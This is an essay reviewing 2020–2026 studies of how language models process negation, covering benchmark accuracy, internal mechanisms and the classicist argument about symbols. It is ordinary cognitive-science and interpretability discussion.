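Classicists argue that a network without built-in symbols cannot treat negation systematically. Language models are a good test of this claim because they are neural networks with no built-in operation for "not". If one learned to apply "not" to whatever it can represent, the classicists' premise would be false, though people might still negate thoughts differently.

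The test is slightly generous to the networks, because their input, unlike a child's, already comes in separate words and parts of words.

### Early failures

The first results supported the classicists. In 2020 Nora Kassner and Hinrich Schütze argued that models of the time, such as BERT, did not learn enough about negation from text alone. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes later studies which found that some of these models did respond to "not" if the prompt gave enough context.

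In 2023 Thinh Hung Truong and colleagues tested GPT-neo, GPT-3 and InstructGPT on six sets of problems. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) reports that the models often answered as if "not" were absent, and that larger models did no better than smaller ones or did worse. Only training the models to follow instructions reduced the problem. If models learned a general "not" simply by getting larger, the larger ones should have done better.

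### Registering "not" and still answering wrongly

Zhou and colleagues gave six models pairs of prompts that differed by one word, such as "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". They checked whether each model gave a correct next word a higher score than an incorrect one. The models were versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Gemma 2, Mistral and OLMo 2 with about seven billion weights each, which is small by the standards of 2026.

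The models were right on 92–97% of prompts without "not", but on only 45–58% of prompts with it. Guessing would give 50%. One completion was "An animal that cannot fly is a bird". Adding "not" did move the scores in the right direction in at least 95% of the pairs, but often by too little to change which answer scored highest.

### How "not" reaches the answer

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Every word has a vector at each layer, and a mechanism called attention carries information from one word's vector to another's. Zhou and colleagues considered two ways a model might use these components to complete "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". It might make all animals more likely and then suppress the amphibians, or it might construct a representation of "not an amphibian" that favours, say, mammals.

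In the early layers of Llama 3.1 and Mistral, attention carries information about "not" to the last word of the phrase it applies to. By the fourth layer, a simple classifier could predict almost perfectly from that word's vector whether the phrase was negated. "Not" changed the vector in roughly the same direction for different phrases, as one would expect if the model were adding a reusable mark for negation. In "not red but round", adding the mark only at "red" would preserve the scope of "not", which applies to "red" but not to "round".

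To find out which layers the answer depended on, the researchers ran a model on a negated prompt but replaced the attention output in a few layers with the output from the matching prompt without "not". They also blocked attention in some layers, so that the last word of the prompt could receive information only from itself and from a marker at the start of the text. Both interventions pointed to the middle layers. In Llama 3.1, accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply when they blocked attention around layer 14.

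Blocking attention around layer 17 had the opposite effect and improved the answers. Attention in these later layers seems to favour "frog" whether or not the prompt contains "not", because frogs are associated with amphibians. The researchers then blocked attention from whichever layer onwards worked best on the test prompts, and the six models' accuracy on negated prompts rose to 64–69%. Choosing the layer on the same prompts slightly inflates these figures, and about a third of the answers were still wrong.

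Zhou and colleagues then examined which words the attention outputs in the middle layers made more likely. For "not gas" they included "solid", and for "not in Asia" they included "America". In more than 80% of examples, another language model found at least one word related to the negated phrase among the words that attention promoted most. In more than 30%, it found a word related to the original idea among those that attention suppressed most. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models both construct the meaning of the negated phrase and suppress the original idea, but mainly construct.

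The 80% figure comes from a lenient procedure. The judging model could search ten words from each of nine layers, and its instructions gave "remaining" as evidence for "not biodegradable". The comparison between 80% and 30% is more reliable because both figures come from the same procedure.

The models seem to replace a negation with a likely contrary, such as "solid" or "America", much as people may turn "not open" into "closed". That works well for guessing the next word, but it loses the difference between "not in Asia" and "in America", since something that is not in Asia could be in Africa.

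### What is not the capital of Spain?

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found a different mechanism. They asked eight models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" and counted how often a model that knew the capital answered "Madrid" anyway. Two of the models were closed (GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5) and six were open (three sizes of Gemma 3, Qwen3.5, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 3).

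The models repeated their original answer in 37–71% of cases. GPT-5.6 Luna did so 52% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 40%. In the Gemma 3 family, the rate fell from 61% for the smallest model to 37% for the largest, whereas size did not help in earlier results.

These questions are strange, and a person might mistake "What is not the capital of Spain?" for a typo. Yoon and colleagues compare the models with theories of how people handle negation, not with people's answers to the same questions, so the rates are poor evidence that the models do worse than people. The pattern of errors is more informative. Models repeated an answer more often when they were more confident of it, although knowing an answer well should make it easier to rule out.

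Most of the analysis of how this happens concerns Gemma 3 with 12 billion weights, in cases where it answered suitably. "Not" shifted the vector at the end of the prompt in nearly the same direction whatever the question was about. Subtracting that shift brought back the original answer in up to 49% of cases. The shift has three effects on later layers:

- Some parts of the network pay less attention to "Spain", which weakens the retrieval of "Madrid".
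- Other parts strengthen the general category, so that the answer is still a city.
- Certain units promote a favourite member of that category, such as "Paris".

The favourite answer stays much the same whatever the original answer was, so the method is unreliable when the favourite is the answer to be ruled out. The Gemma model changed its answer 53% of the time when the two differed, but only 34% of the time when they matched. This mechanism mostly suppresses "Madrid" and promotes another answer, whereas a general operation would use "Madrid" to work out what to exclude.

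Yoon and colleagues then trained the model on negated questions. Ordinary training on sample answers made it change its answer far more often overall, but only by relying on a few stock replies. When the question ruled out the favourite answer, the model's success rate fell from 34% to 19%. Another method corrected the model more strongly when it was more confident of its original answer. This raised the rate of changed answers from 58% to 97% on the kind of question used in training and from 47% to 85% on five other kinds, with varied replies. So the weakness comes partly from training, though a changed answer does not prove that the model worked out what to exclude.

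The two studies may both be right, because they tested different things. "Not a gas" leaves a couple of obvious alternatives, which a model can learn to represent together, but "not the capital of Spain" leaves every other city in the world, with no obvious alternative among them.

### "Incorrect" and "not correct"

A general operation should also work the same way however a sentence expresses it. Hasan and colleagues tested this by asking 29 models questions about probability. In one, the model is told "Savir must be at the party" and asked whether it is true that Savir will probably be there. The right answer is yes. If the model is instead asked whether this is incorrect, or whether it is not correct, Hasan and colleagues count "no" as the right answer.

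Across all the models, accuracy was 52.3% when the negation was a prefix, as in "incorrect" or "invalid", and 33.6% when it was the word "not". The difference was largest for some of the better models. But as Hasan and colleagues acknowledge, "Is it not correct that Savir will probably be there?" can also be a way of asking someone to agree. On that reading, the right answer is yes. The last column of the table shows what the models would have scored on that reading, which is 100% minus the column before it because these models almost always answered yes or no.

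| Model | "Incorrect" or "invalid" | "Not correct" or "not valid" | The same answers, if the question invites agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 17.5% | 82.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1% | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | 91.5% | 37.2% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 4, 12 billion weights | 77.6% | 13.7% | 86.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 63.2% | 29.8% | 70.2% |

Both Claude models do slightly better with "not" than with the prefix when we score them this way. They may have understood the question as many English speakers would. But this can't be the whole explanation, because "Is it not probable that Savir will be at the party?" invites agreement just as much, and the 29 models averaged 56.5% on it under the strict reading, about the same as with prefixes.

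Unambiguous negation reduced accuracy less, from 71% for "Is it true that" to 58% for "Is it false that". Hasan and colleagues switched off written reasoning where they could, so these figures describe quick answers. Many of the errors also had little to do with negation. Twenty of the 29 models did no better than chance either on questions whose answer was yes or on questions whose answer was no, often because they favoured one reply regardless of the question.

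### When the prompt defines "not"

Models did much better when the prompt explained what "not" meant. Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, gave them sets of rules in which "not" means that something cannot be proved, like a negated condition in a production system. The hardest sets contain loops. The lost key provides a simple one:

- The key is in the coat if it is not in the drawer.
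- The key is in the drawer if it is not in the coat.

Whether the key is in the coat depends on how we treat the loop, and logicians have several ways of doing so. The answer is yes if the key only has to be in the coat in one consistent outcome, and no if it has to be there in all of them. On a three-valued reading, the answer is "undefined". A program that tries to prove the claim step by step will go round the loop forever.

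Bao and colleagues told the models which of these readings to apply to 120 sets of rules. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were right every time. An older model, o4-mini, was nearly perfect except on the three-valued reading, where it scored 81%. Three open models (Qwen2.5-Coder, Llama 3 and a version of DeepSeek-R1) scored between 31% and 74% across the readings. Reordering the rules changed these three models' answers in more than half of cases, but made almost no difference to Claude Sonnet 5 and none to GPT-5.6 Sol.

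Models' ability to switch between four meanings of "not" on request is the best evidence against the classicists' premise, because it takes more than recalling which words usually go together. But the two top models were tested on rule sets of only one size, and none of the rules contained a double negation. The models also wrote out their reasoning, so they could use the text as working memory, and a classicist may count that text as part of a symbolic system.

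Claude Sonnet 5 got everything right in one study but answered "Madrid"-style questions wrongly 40% of the time in another. It seems able to apply "not" correctly when the task makes the rules explicit, but less reliably when a familiar question contains an unexpected "not". The strongest public models of late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra according to Epoch AI's index of benchmarks, came out after all these studies and may well make fewer mistakes of this kind. Analyses of models' internals lag further behind the strongest models, since they require access to a model's weights and mostly cover small open models.

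### Scope and structure inside the network

Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, directly tested whether models can identify a negation's scope, the words it applies to. They gave two small models, GPT-J from 2021 and Qwen3-4B, ten worked examples and no instructions, followed by a new sentence such as "I do not call customer service often". The models had to find either the negation word or its scope, here "call customer service often".

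Qwen3-4B correctly copied out the words in the negation's scope for 76% of sentences and correctly bracketed them for 70%, but it gave the last word of the scope correctly for only 33%. Neither Qwen3-4B nor GPT-J ever succeeded in marking each word with a 0 or a 1. A simple baseline scored about 56% in every format, and GPT-J never clearly beat it. One might expect a model that had worked out the scope to be able to report it in any format, although learning a format from ten examples is a separate skill.

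The researchers also extracted a vector that summarised each task from the model's activity on the examples, then inserted it while the model processed a new sentence without examples. For finding the negation word, the vector recovered 80–90% of the answers the models had got right with examples. For scope, it recovered half at best and sometimes none.

Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest that the models may struggle to grasp scope from examples. But reporting the scope of "not" is different from using it to understand a sentence. Plenty of people who understand the sentence about customer service would have trouble bracketing the words that "not" applies to, but that doesn't mean they ignore scope when they listen.

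Stronger evidence of structure comes from McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. They replaced the vectors that GPT-OSS-20b, an open model, uses for its input with sums of tensor products, which co-author Paul Smolensky developed to combine each item with a role. The model's behaviour changed little. Its tasks included syllogisms, such as inferring from "No polite agents are painters" and "All gamblers are painters" that no gamblers are polite agents. Syllogisms were its weakest task, with 76% correct before any replacement.

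In another test, the researchers edited the vector for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that "clever" described the lawyer. The network then behaved as if the sentence had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". Their method also worked for some new combinations, such as "scientist" as the subject of a sentence. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought networks could not guarantee this kind of recombination.

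The same edit would make a good test of negation. If moving "not" from one role to another made the model treat "not red but round" as "red but not round", then the roles would determine the scope of the negation. McCoy and colleagues also studied how seven models represent a whole sentence at its final full stop, and found that roles based on word order fitted much better than roles based on grammar. This result suggests caution, because word order alone can mislead. In "the key that is not in the drawer is in the coat", the grammar determines that "not" applies to "in the drawer" rather than "in the coat".

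### What the successes and errors mean

Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, argue that neural networks now match people on the behaviour that psychologists once took as evidence for mental symbols. The networks combine familiar ideas in new ways, produce sentences nobody has written before, and can learn a new task from a few examples. Griffiths and colleagues propose that symbolic systems describe the problems minds have to solve, and that minds solve them approximately, through processes more like those of neural networks. On this view, logic would describe what follows from "the key is not in the drawer", but not how people work it out.

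They concede that gaps remain. Changing the capitalisation or misspelling a word can alter a language model's behaviour. Language models also learn from trillions of words, whereas estimates for people range from 10 million to 100 million. The networks show these abilities only after training on language, mathematics, computer code and other material that symbolic systems produced. A classicist could say that the networks acquired their structure from minds that already had it.

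Classicists can reply that the successful networks have acquired structured representations of negation. McCoy and colleagues' results support this, as does the finding that "not" shifts a model's vectors in a common direction. Fodor and Pylyshyn require mental representations to have constituents, but they don't require this structure to be innate. However, this reply gives up the claim that a network needs built-in symbols. It also reopens the dispute over implementation, because vectors that only approximate a symbolic structure may not count as having constituents.

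Alternatively, a classicist can point to the models' errors. If a model's accuracy on "What is not the capital of Spain?" depends on how well it knows the capital, then it is responding to more than the form of the question. But adults also get some negations wrong, and classicists excuse them by separating what people know from how well they perform. Zhou and colleagues' findings would justify the same excuse for language models, because the right response to "not" was present inside the network and later layers overrode it.

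Yoon and colleagues' findings are harder to excuse in this way. In their account, the method of negation is itself at fault, since it relies on a favourite alternative even when it works. A classicist could accept both sets of results by saying that only some models have structured negation. In that case, models whose vectors fit a role structure more closely should repeat the denied answer less often. Researchers could check this by applying McCoy and colleagues' method to the models Yoon and colleagues tested.
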